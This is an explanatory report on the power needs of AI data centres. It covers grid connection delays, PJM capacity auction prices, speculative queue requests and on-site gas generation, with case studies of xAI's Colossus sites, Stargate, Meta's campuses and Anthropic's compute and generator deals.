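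Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equal to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If they use as much power per unit of computing as OpenAI's chips, they need about 18 gigawatts of capacity. At an average of 71% of that capacity, they would use as much electricity in a year as 10 to 11 million American homes. This conversion is rough because OpenAI's figure probably leaves out cooling and losses, Google's and Amazon's own chips differ from Nvidia's in power use, and companies may have taken longer to install new chips than the estimate assumes.

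According to the 2025 study, AI capacity could plausibly exceed 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, and 50 gigawatts in the United States, assuming the country keeps half of the total. That part of the forecast looks cautious. The world's AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, so power must have about doubled, and at that pace the total would pass 100 gigawatts during 2028. But the pace may not last. Investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that it can keep rising so fast unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

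### Training one model at several sites

A lab that can't get enough power in one place can divide the work among several sites. Inference is easy to spread out because each request needs only one copy of the model, and most experiments are small enough to fit at any site. A single large training run is harder to split because all of its chips work on the same model.

In the usual method, every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the training data. After each step, each site has a list of small corrections, one for each weight in the model. The sites exchange their lists, and each applies the average, so the copies stay identical.

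For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per correction, each site has to send a 2-terabyte list of corrections at each step. This would take 1.6 seconds over a fibre link that carries 10 terabits a second. That is tolerable if a step takes 20 seconds, and some of the exchange can happen while the chips are still calculating. Distance matters much less, because light takes about 0.4 milliseconds to cover 50 miles of fibre and 8 milliseconds to cover 1,000. The main problem with a long link is therefore its cost.

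Other traffic has to stay inside one site. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so a lab splits each copy across many chips, which pass partial results to one another many times a second. Every site therefore still needs a substantial cluster of its own.

A lab can reduce the traffic between sites by exchanging corrections less often. If each site in the example works alone for 100 steps between exchanges, the average flow falls from 800 gigabits a second to 8, which an ordinary commercial link can carry. But the sites' copies of the model diverge, and the lab may have to do more computing to get an equally good model. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide between sites. Distant sites can run the practice attempts and send back only the results, and the main site occasionally sends them an updated model.

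EPRI reports that developers have already synchronised training across data centres 15–50 miles apart, and Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next model comes to about 425 megawatts, which four linked sites could supply with just over 100 megawatts each. Four grid connections of that size are usually much easier to find than one of 425 megawatts.

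Splitting a training run across sites does not change its total electricity demand, and sites within 50 miles of each other often depend on the same power plants and transmission lines. Using nearby sites helps if the local substation is too small, but if the whole region is short of power, the sites have to be much farther apart. A synchronised run also moves at the speed of its slowest site, and a power cut at one site can delay the rest. Training across sites therefore helps most when a company already has several large campuses in different regions, as Google does. A younger company with one big site would first have to secure power elsewhere.

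## Why can a large data centre wait years for a grid connection?

A lab that needs power at a new site usually depends on the local utility, and the wait can be longer than the time it takes to put up the building. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, who says developers typically ask for a gigawatt within two years. She expects 50–60% of American data centre projects to miss their target dates, though this is one insurer's forecast. Developers control their own buildings, but the power may depend on a substation, a transmission line and a power plant that belong to other companies. American utilities are also out of practice at expanding the grid, because electricity demand grew little between 2000 and 2023.

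### One gigawatt, step by step

PJM Interconnection operates the high-voltage grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. A developer that wants a gigawatt for a data centre campus there secures land and files an application that gives the location, the maximum load and the date when each part of the campus will need power.

Engineers then study what the new load would do to the grid. They simulate the hours of highest demand with the data centre running, and remove a line or a power plant from the model to see whether anything else overloads. They also check what happens if the data centre suddenly disconnects. A brief dip in voltage can make a data centre switch to its backup supply, which leaves the grid with far more electricity than it needs. PJM proposed new rules on these disconnections after an incident in its region on 22 July 2026.

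These studies are slow. In November 2026 PJM asked federal regulators to approve a single 12-month study for large loads and new power plants together, which it described in its filing as "twice as fast as the current process", according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. That implies the current process takes about two years. PJM admits that it duplicates work by studying customers and power plants separately. It wouldn't accept the first applications for the faster process until late November 2027.

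If the study finds overloads, the utility designs the upgrades, agrees with the developer on who pays, applies for permits and orders equipment. It has good reason to wait for the developer's money before ordering expensive equipment, because otherwise its other customers may have to pay for a substation that nobody uses. Crews then build and test the upgrades and energise the site, often in stages as each building opens.

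The times might add up as follows at two sites, one beside a strong substation and one that needs a new transmission line. The study times are the goal and the current pace given in PJM's filing, and the other times are assumptions for illustration.

| Stage | Easy site | Difficult site |
|---|---|---|
| Land and application | 3 months | 6 months |
| Load study | 1 year | 2 years |
| Permits, equipment and construction of upgrades | 2 years | 6 years |
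| Testing and energising | 3 months | 6 months |
| Total | 3.5 years | 9 years |

The large American sites in Epoch AI's data took 1 to 3.6 years to build, so the power and the buildings at the easy site could be ready at about the same time. At the difficult site, a developer that started building on the day it applied might have to wait more than five years without a grid connection.

The Greater London Authority says a new data centre connection may take 7 to 13 years in London, compared with 3 to 7 years in other European markets. More than three quarters of 50 British data centre developers polled said they were exploring sites abroad, citing delays of up to eight years, according to City AM's *London's £10bn data centre boom accelerates amid AI power crunch*.

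Few developers would knowingly finish a site years before its power arrives, because an idle gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $22 million a day. That cost is mostly for the chips, so an empty building loses much less. A developer that expects a long wait should therefore delay its chip order, and to outsiders the project will look as if it never quite starts. Companies sometimes misjudge the timing, and City AM quotes Microsoft complaining of "having chips but no electricity".

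### Plants, lines, transformers and turbines

A "power shortage" can mean too few power plants, transmission lines, transformers or gas turbines, and a site may lack only one of them.

Electricity is short mainly when demand peaks. The grid has plenty on a mild spring night but may run low on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, and a data centre adds to demand at those times because it runs constantly. New power plants take years to come online. Osmonbekov reports that Berkeley Lab, a US government research centre, found a median of five years between requesting a grid connection and coming online for American power projects that did so in 2025, a figure that excludes abandoned projects.

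A region can run short of electricity even when there is plenty 200 miles away, because transmission lines can carry only so much. Transmission limits are a large part of London's problem, and the Greater London Authority finds them particularly in the west of the city. PJM has a milder version of the problem, in which late transmission upgrades significantly affected how much power it could count on moving into the Mid-Atlantic area and the part of Virginia that has the world's largest cluster of data centres.

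Transformers lower transmission voltage to a level that a site can use. A gigawatt campus needs several very large ones, which manufacturers build to order. Even a site next to a strong line, in a region with spare power, can wait for a transformer. Delivery dates depend on the design and on whether the buyer has already reserved a place in a factory's schedule, so two utilities may have very different waits for similar equipment. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes that year's capacity shortage partly to "global supply chain friction".

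A shortage of gas turbines, the main machines in gas power plants, prolongs the shortage of plants. It also affects developers that try to avoid the grid by generating their own power, because they need turbines too. PJM counted 5,639 more megawatts of gas capacity in July 2026 than in its previous auction, but the increase came mainly from coal plants that had switched to gas, plants that hadn't taken part before, and a more generous formula for crediting existing plants.

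### Why a queue overstates demand

Connection queues make the shortages look worse than they are. In Britain, contracts for new connections rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025. About 73 gigawatts of this was for 315 data centre projects, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by Ofgem, the British energy regulator. Britain's peak demand was 45 gigawatts.

| Size of data centre | Projects | Total requested | Share of requests |
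|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 MW | 109 | 4.9 GW | 7% |
| 100–500 MW | 166 | 36.6 GW | 50% |
| Over 500 MW | 40 | 31.4 GW | 43% |

Developers probably won't build all of this. Ofgem estimates that the projects would cost £693 billion, about 23% of Britain's yearly economic output. That is considerably more than the roughly $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026.

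A cautious developer applies for more grid connections than it needs, because any one site may fail to get land, planning permission or power. It then builds on whichever site is ready first. If it applies for one gigawatt in each of four places, the queue grows by four gigawatts but demand will grow by only one.

Other applicants never intend to run a data centre. Ofgem describes "powered land" developers, who secure a site, planning permission and a connection and then sell the package. A connection greatly raises the land's value, and a place in the queue has been cheap to get and keep, so one or two sales can pay for a whole portfolio of applications. Several such developers may be competing for the same few tenants. At least 9 gigawatts of the data centre projects in Britain's transmission queue began as battery projects and switched between May 2024 and August 2025.

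Even serious projects may not use all the power they request. A campus fills up over several years, and even a full one uses less than its maximum power on average. Network companies still have to plan for the full amount requested.

Speculative requests delay other projects. If a project that will never open is first in line for the last 200 megawatts at a substation, the next applicant may have to wait for a new substation. Planners also spend scarce time studying upgrades that may be unnecessary. Ofgem says that since wider reforms of the British queue, about 7.8 gigawatts of projects have had their connection dates brought forward by an average of six years, which suggests that the queue itself caused much of their wait. Ofgem now proposes a refundable fee to discourage weak data centre applications.

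American totals have the same weakness. PJM lists speculative requests among the problems its November filing is meant to fix, and it has warned about counting the same large load twice in its forecasts. Its 2025 forecast had peak demand growing by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, including 30 from data centres.

### How the shortage appears in PJM's prices

PJM holds a capacity auction to make sure it will have enough power plants. It forecasts the highest demand in a future year, adds a reserve, and invites offers from plant owners who promise to be available and customers who promise to cut their use. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, and pays everyone it accepts the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day. This payment is for being available, and plants earn additional money when they generate electricity.

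PJM discounts each plant's full output because not all of it is dependable. In July 2026 suppliers offered plants and demand cuts with a nominal capacity of about 180,000 megawatts, which PJM counted as 139,595. PJM aims for enough reserve that a shortage should force it to cut off customers on no more than one day in ten years.

The auction figures for recent years in PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) show how quickly the surplus disappeared. Each auction year runs from June to May.

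| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Reserve secured | Reserve target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

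The last three prices were the highest that regulators allowed, so they understate how tight the market has become. Without the cap, the July 2026 price would have been $554.72 and the total cost $29.7 billion, according to a PJM simulation that Phillips cites in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*. Even at the cap, PJM ended up 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement. It will therefore have less in reserve if a heatwave arrives or several plants fail, though this doesn't mean that it expects blackouts in 2028.

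So far, high prices have attracted very few of the new plants they are meant to encourage. The July auction secured only 525 megawatts from new plants and expansions of existing ones, less than a tenth of the shortfall. This is partly because PJM held the auction about 23 months before the supply year, rather than the usual three years or more, and a new plant typically takes five years. PJM acknowledges in its report that the cap may also discourage investment.

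The capacity price does little to discourage data centres. At $325, a site with a peak demand of one gigawatt would pay roughly $119 million a year for capacity, up from about $11 million at the 2024/25 price. The higher figure is still less than 2% of the site's yearly cost in Epoch AI's cost model. Households pay the same price without earning revenue from AI.

### How much of the cost comes from data centres?

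Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost, or 38%, to data centres, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions, the monitor puts their share at $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%. These figures measure the extra cost that data centres cause for everyone, including by raising the price paid to existing plants, rather than what data centres themselves pay.

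Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed 40% of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centres, and nearly all of that to data centres not yet built. Customers are therefore paying partly for forecast demand, which can include some of the doubtful projects that fill the queues. If a quarter of the 30 gigawatts of data centre growth that PJM expects by 2030 never appears, demand would be 7.5 gigawatts lower than forecast, a difference larger than the whole shortfall in the July auction.

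State consumer advocates and the monitor want PJM to remove data centres from the forecast before it holds the next auction (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). The monitor fears that including them could cost customers another $5–10 billion. PJM's board refused in late November to move the auction, due to run from 9 to 15 December (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*). The board argues that buying less would make the grid less reliable when capacity is already short. Both sides have a point, because customers waste billions if PJM buys too much, and PJM can't build the missing plants in time if it buys too little.

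Data centres also explain only part of the rise in prices. PJM changed how it credits plants for reliability for the 2025/26 auction, in which prices rose ninefold. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put most of the blame on PJM's auction design and modelling, and estimate that errors in its model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells data on AI and energy, and had to reconstruct PJM's model from outside. Their explanation and the monitor's can both be partly right, because a badly designed auction can turn a modest rise in demand into a very large rise in price.

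Capacity is only one part of the bill. Monitoring Analytics (2026) found that the total cost of wholesale power in PJM rose by about 50% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Based on its figures, capacity accounts for roughly a third of that increase and the electricity itself for about 60%. Utility Dive reported that data centres' effect on capacity prices made up 9% of the wholesale price from January to July 2026. That share excludes anything they added to the cost of the electricity itself or its transmission.

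### Does 19% growth against 2% show a shortage?

According to the insurance broker Howden, cited in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026), the power going to American data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while the capacity of the grid has grown by only 2%. These rates alone don't show that data centres have used up the grid's capacity, because a small customer can grow quickly for a long time without using up a large system.

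Comparing the two growth rates is misleading because data centres start from a much smaller base. By Howden's own figures, they used about 5% of American grid capacity in 2025, or five of every 100 gigawatts. Growth of 19% would add 0.95 gigawatts to that demand in the next year, while 2% growth in the grid would add two gigawatts of capacity, about twice as much. At constant rates, the yearly increase in data centre demand wouldn't exceed the yearly increase in grid capacity until around 2030.

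But Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, attributes only about half of the growth in American demand to data centres, and the rest to electric vehicles, heating and new factories. If he is right, total demand would grow by 1.9 gigawatts for every 2 gigawatts of capacity added to the grid, which leaves almost nothing to spare. Some of the new capacity will also be in the wrong part of the country or unavailable at peak hours.

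The average growth rate since 2000 also looks higher because it is measured from a very low starting point. Growth of 19% a year for 25 years multiplies a quantity by about 77, so Howden's figures imply that data centres took only about 0.1% of grid capacity in 2000.

Howden also estimates that data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power off the grid in 2030 to keep their share of grid power at 5%. Simple compounding gives a similar figure, 54%, but nothing requires their share to stay at 5%, and Howden considers so much off-grid power unlikely. The estimate does show that the present trend can't continue for long unless the grid expands much faster. PJM's shrinking reserve is better evidence of a shortage today, because it measures dependable supply against expected peak demand in the same place.

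### The supercomputer at Loughton

A site in Loughton, on the edge of London, shows what a missing connection can do to one project. Nscale, a British cloud company, planned to install AI chips there with 50 megawatts of power at first and up to 90 later. The British government promoted the site as the country's largest AI supercomputer under domestic control. Its opening date has moved twice:

| Reported | Expected opening | Reason for the change |
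|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Original plan |
| Spring 2026 | Second quarter of 2027 | Newer Nvidia chips |
| September 2026 | Early to mid-2030s | Not enough power from the grid |

The first date comes from Capacity Media's *Nscale to invest £2bn in UK data centres for AI computing expansion* and the second from Eastern Eye's *Microsoft-backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands and bill fears*. Nscale says the first delay had nothing to do with the grid. TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* reports that the land was still a working scaffolding yard in March 2026, so the project might well have missed 2027 even with a grid connection. But a late start to construction can't explain a wait into the 2030s.

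Nscale blames a "London-wide grid issue". According to Formosa Deportiva's *Launch of UKs largest AI supercomputer delayed by power supply problems*, the local network company, UK Power Networks, won't discuss individual projects but says many data centres due to connect to its network are waiting for work on the national transmission system. If Loughton is one of them, a new local substation wouldn't be enough. Nscale is looking into generating power on site and says it remains committed to the project.

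Network companies seldom talk about particular customers, so outsiders often can't tell whether a late project lacks power, money or a tenant. At Loughton, Microsoft was the only customer to have signed up, and it withdrew over the power supply, according to ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*.

Microsoft can absorb the loss of Loughton fairly easily. The site's full 90 megawatts would have been less than 3% of the power planned for Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, and Microsoft is still working with Nscale in Norway, Portugal and the United States. Nscale has more at stake, since it was preparing for a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $35 billion when it lost the only customer for its best-known British site.

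## How do AI companies get power sooner, and who has gained?

AI companies that don't want to wait for a grid connection have bought gas turbines, moved into old factories and rented chips from competitors. These shortcuts usually cost more than an ordinary connection. But electricity is so cheap compared with the equipment it runs that a company can pay far above the normal price and still be better off than if it had waited.

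### What a year's delay costs

A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs $526 million, and doubling the price would add the same amount. Idle equipment is far more expensive, at $22 million a day in Epoch AI's cost model.

| One gigawatt | Cost |
|---|---|
| Electricity for a year at $60 per megawatt-hour | $0.53 billion |
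| Electricity for a year at $120 per megawatt-hour | $1.05 billion |
| Idle equipment for a month | $0.66 billion |
| Idle equipment for a year | $8.0 billion |

Leaving installed equipment idle for a month costs more than a year of electricity. An operator could pay about $240 per megawatt-hour, four times the normal price, for five years before the extra cost matched that of leaving the equipment idle for one year.

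Operators that delay their chip orders mainly lose the profit they would have made. Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue per dollar spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, a gigawatt that costs $8.5 billion a year would bring in $17.7 billion, a surplus of $9.2 billion before wages and payments to cloud partners. That rate is an average across Anthropic's compute, and the next gigawatt may earn much less. But even a tenth of the surplus is more than the $526 million that doubling the electricity price would cost.

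SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, made a more dramatic claim to investors in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that he said new computing capacity pays for itself in under a year at current prices. If he meant the full cost of a site, roughly $30 billion per gigawatt, each month of delay would cost at least $2.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site. But Johnsen was promoting his own company's business, and rents could fall as more capacity opens.

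Waiting lets a company install newer chips, which do more work per watt. A company also gains little from having capacity before it has customers to use it. Paying extra for earlier power therefore makes the most sense when customers are already waiting, as Anthropic's were in 2026.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

According to Arshad, the most common shortcut is to burn natural gas at the site, which is part of what the industry calls "bring your own power". A gas turbine works like a jet engine connected to a generator, and some at data centres are converted jet engines. Small turbines arrive on trailers and can start within weeks or months if there is a gas pipeline nearby. The large turbines in ordinary power plants use less fuel per unit of electricity but take years to obtain and install.

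Piston engines are another option. Each one typically produces only a few megawatts, so a gigawatt site needs hundreds, but it loses very little power when one breaks down. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly paid $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators, or $2 billion per gigawatt. This allows a rough estimate of what on-site power costs:

| Part of the cost | Assumption | Per megawatt-hour |
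|---|---|---|
| Engines | $2 billion per gigawatt, a quarter extra as spares, repaid over ten years at 8% interest | $47 |
| Gas | $4 per million British thermal units (BTU), and 8.5 million BTU per megawatt-hour | $34 |
| Maintenance | | $10 |
| Total | | $91 |

That is about 50% more than power at $60, or an extra $240 million a year for a gigawatt site running at 90%. The estimate depends heavily on the price of gas, but a year's delay would still cost more unless the engines were several times more expensive.

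Pollution is a bigger drawback. Turbines and engines emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog and can make asthma worse. A gigawatt of gas power running all year emits roughly 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as 900,000 American cars. A site without a grid connection also has to provide its own backup for every failure.

Fuel cells also run on gas but convert it to electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They emit very little nitrogen oxide, which can make a permit easier to get, and crews can add them in small blocks. They usually cost more than engines, their cells wear out after several years, and they still emit carbon dioxide.

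### Batteries, flexible use and ready-made sites

Batteries can absorb the sudden power swings that occur when thousands of chips start or stop together, and they can carry a site through a short peak, but they can't replace a power plant because something else has to charge them. Barrientos reports in *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Build More AI Computing Power* that SemiAnalysis counts 1,377 Tesla Megapacks at Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest data centre, with about 5.9 gigawatt-hours of storage installed or planned. If fully charged, they could run a one-gigawatt site for nearly six hours or cover a 300-megawatt shortfall for about 20 hours.

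A data centre can also promise to use less power at peak hours. The utility may then be able to connect the data centre before finishing new lines or plants, because the grid has spare capacity for most of the year. When the utility asks for a cut, the operator pauses experiments, moves users' requests to another region or switches to batteries and generators.

Cutting a data centre's load at peak times costs surprisingly little. If a one-gigawatt site halves its load for 100 hours a year, about $46 million worth of equipment time goes unused. At PJM's latest capacity price, halving the site's peak demand could save it up to $60 million a year, so the promise might pay for itself even if the connection came no sooner. The promise is harder to keep in a heatwave, which can last for days and affect several regions at once while users still expect answers. The utility also has to trust the operator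 to cut its load. Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to reduce its use at peak demand, but was still working out how to apply its electricity pledges to capacity it leases in existing data centres, according to IBTimes UK.

Some developers look for a site that already has power. An old factory may have a large substation, and a closed power plant has transmission lines and often a gas supply. OpenAI's project at Lordstown, Ohio, will probably use a substation already serving the Foxconn plant there, according to Epoch AI, but the site will likely provide no more than 0.3 gigawatts. Good sites like these are scarce, and few are large enough for the biggest campuses.

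The quickest way to get power is to rent capacity that another company has already built. A tenant can start within weeks, but its rent covers the landlord's costs and profit.

### Colossus 1 and 2

Elon Musk's xAI used several of these methods at once. It put its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in a former appliance factory. SemiAnalysis estimates that xAI got about 150 megawatts of capacity ready in 122 days. By February 2025 the site's computing capacity had doubled to the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI.

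xAI began building Colossus 2 in March 2025. The Memphis grid couldn't supply enough electricity, so xAI bought a closed Duke Energy power plant across the state line in Mississippi, according to 24.KG's *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений*. By January 2026, xAI was using seven 35-megawatt turbines, with batteries to smooth the load. Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* reports that Epoch AI called the location unusual and suggested xAI might have chosen Mississippi to get approval faster.

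Colossus 2 grew quickly, though more slowly than Musk claimed. On 17 January 2026 he announced that it was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site had enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts and probably wouldn't reach a gigawatt until May, as ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* reports. It has since become the largest known AI data centre, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power by late November, according to Epoch AI.

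*SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime*, by Tom's Hardware, summarises SemiAnalysis's estimates of how SpaceX, which now owns xAI, will power the site:

| Source | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 89 gas turbines on site | About 2.5 GW |
| Turbines that emission limits allow in the long run | About 1.24 GW |
| Planned grid connection | About 1.2 GW |
| Remaining shortfall, for batteries and changes in load to cover | About 0.3 GW |

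An agreement with Mississippi lets SpaceX run the extra turbines temporarily, and SpaceX has promised to phase them out by July 2027. It therefore still needs a grid connection, but it didn't have to wait for one before switching on the chips. SemiAnalysis finds that SpaceX now starts work on some buildings before deciding how to power them.

Getting power this quickly burdens people who live nearby. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center complained that xAI was running dozens of turbines in Memphis without air permits, near neighbourhoods that already had heavy industry. xAI argued that temporary turbines didn't need permits in their first year, and the county later approved 15 of them. The center has also challenged the emissions permits at a Mississippi site where xAI installed eight converted jet engines that together produce up to 400 megawatts, according to *Anthropic skips six-year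 waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*, by Tom's Hardware.

A turbine on a trailer pollutes as much as the same turbine on a concrete base, even if the temporary exemption was legally sound. SpaceX can fairly reply that the extra units in Mississippi have an end date and that a grid connection will replace much of their output. But residents breathe the exhaust until then, and most of the benefit goes to SpaceX and its customers.

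The company is also trying to secure its supply of equipment. xAI bought $2 billion of mobile gas turbines, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026). In July 2026 SpaceX acquired APR Energy, which owns more than a gigawatt of trailer-mounted generators, and in August it was reportedly starting to make its own turbine blades because some take 60–90 weeks to arrive. Musk says he is "highly confident" that SpaceX can build 10 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027. SemiAnalysis thinks it could build even more if permits, chips and power all arrive on time, but that is a big assumption. SemiAnalysis had counted only about 3.6 gigawatts under construction.

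### Stargate, from Abilene outward

Stargate is OpenAI's $500 billion programme of data centres with partners including Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI announced it at the White House in January 2025. In April 2026 Epoch AI counted seven American sites, which together should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. Only the site in Abilene, Texas, was running, with 0.3 gigawatts.

Abilene has since grown to 824 megawatts of IT power. Its computing capacity rose from the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s in September 2025 to 510,000 in May 2026 and just over a million in late November. Crusoe, the developer, bought 29 gas turbines for the site that can together produce up to 986 megawatts, and the campus also uses the grid. Oracle owns the computing equipment, so OpenAI gets the capacity as a tenant without running a power plant.

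A tenant can also change its plans, as OpenAI did when it pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the owner and user of that expansion, which should reach the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s in November 2027, more than all of Colossus 2 has now. OpenAI may have found better sites, but Microsoft gets a large campus next to one that is already operating.

The other American sites are further behind. Epoch AI expects the New Mexico site to reach 1,750 megawatts of IT power in 2028, about twice Abilene's current size. OpenAI has said that Lordstown and a site in Milam County, Texas, could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts by 2027. But Lordstown has banned further data centres, and residents have opposed the Michigan project, so OpenAI may find it harder to expand those sites.

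### Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta has put speed first at Prometheus, its AI site in New Albany, Ohio, and size first at its other main AI site. Prometheus went from almost no computing capacity in September 2025 to the equivalent of about 410,000 H100s in January 2026 and 760,000 in May. Meta saved construction time by putting some servers in tent-like structures, and the pipeline company Williams has been building gas plants nearby to help power the site. In 2026 Prometheus twice became the largest AI data centre in the world by computing capacity.

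Its growth then slowed. Epoch AI had expected it to reach about a million H100 equivalents by October, but Epoch AI's latest figure is 770,000, with 676 megawatts of IT power. Starting fast with temporary buildings and on-site gas evidently doesn't guarantee that the next stage will be finished on time.

Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is much larger and is taking longer to build. Meta plans to power it with natural gas and the grid, working with the utility Entergy. The tracker TensorFeed lists an announced capacity of 5 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure, 1,632 megawatts of IT power in 2028, partly because it leaves out stages that are still uncertain. Construction was visible by December 2024, but Epoch AI expected the site to have no computing capacity at the end of 2026. Colossus 2, by contrast,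 was running chips within eight months of its start. Meta is waiting longer for a supply it can use for decades, and the delay matters less because it has Prometheus and many older sites in the meantime.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic has mostly acquired power by renting chips in other companies' buildings. Its October 2025 agreement with Google covered up to a million Google chips and was due to bring more than a gigawatt online in 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips*, 2025). In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for about 3.5 more gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027 (Quartz, 2026). By June it reported 5 gigawatts from those two companies and up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon (eido-askayo, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, 2026).

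Its share-sale prospectus gives the financial terms, which Tom's Hardware collected:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, starting in 2026 and later | Only after a default |
| Google and other suppliers of Google chips | $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
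| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
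| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure the building |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only after a serious breach by AMD |

Under its contracts with Google and Amazon, Anthropic must pay a minimum amount even if it doesn't use the capacity. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes the company telling investors that if it spends too little, "we must pay Google the difference". That guaranteed payment gives the suppliers a reason to secure land and power years ahead.

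SpaceX offered something the others couldn't, which was a lot of capacity at once. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Two weeks later it added newer chips in Colossus 2. The deal then kept growing:

| Disclosed in 2026 | Most that Anthropic might spend |
|---|---|
| May | Nearly $45 billion |
| September | $84.5 billion |
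| October | $120.5 billion |

Anthropic expects SpaceX to finish delivering everything in December. The monthly payment will then be about $3.1 billion, or $37 billion a year, which is almost as much as Anthropic's entire compute spending at its third-quarter pace.

Anthropic used the new capacity to double the five-hour usage limits of its coding tool on paid plans and to stop lowering them at busy times, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Some users had been moving to Codex, OpenAI's competing tool, because of those limits. Anthropic had evidently been held back by a lack of finished capacity rather than money, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures in thezvi. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) suggests that the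 shortage also arose because Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor.

### Anthropic's gas generators

Anthropic is trying to control more of its power supply. In late September 2026 it took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of generators from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas equipment supplier, for about $3.4 billion, according to the Financial Times. The newspaper called it the largest known single purchase of power equipment by an AI lab. Neither company has confirmed the deal. Both declined to comment to the Financial Times (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Buys Power For AI Data Centres In $3.4 Billion Deal*), and Reuters couldn't immediately verify it (*Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*).

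Some reports describe the machines as turbines, but LB.ua's summary of the Financial Times article calls them gas engines. Caterpillar, which is to supply them, sells both. OnePWR had ordered the machines about two years earlier and needed more money to complete the orders. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, but instead took over the orders, along with the engineering and construction capacity to install the machines. This gave it OnePWR's place in a queue that can last years.

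Anthropic's generator purchase could power about one gigawatt of IT equipment if the company keeps a fifth of the generators in reserve and if cooling and power losses add 30% to the equipment's demand. That would be useful, but small compared with the capacity Anthropic has ordered from its cloud suppliers.

The generators fit the company's Anthropic Direct plan, in which it leases chips and places them in data centres that partners run for it. The partners normally provide the power, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, and Anthropic lists late power connections among the risks. If a partner has land and a gas pipeline but no power equipment, Anthropic's generators could help it open sooner. But Anthropic would then share responsibility for the pollution, which is why Shakeel Hashim, founder of the publication Transformer, called the purchase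 "pretty grim".

### How the companies compare

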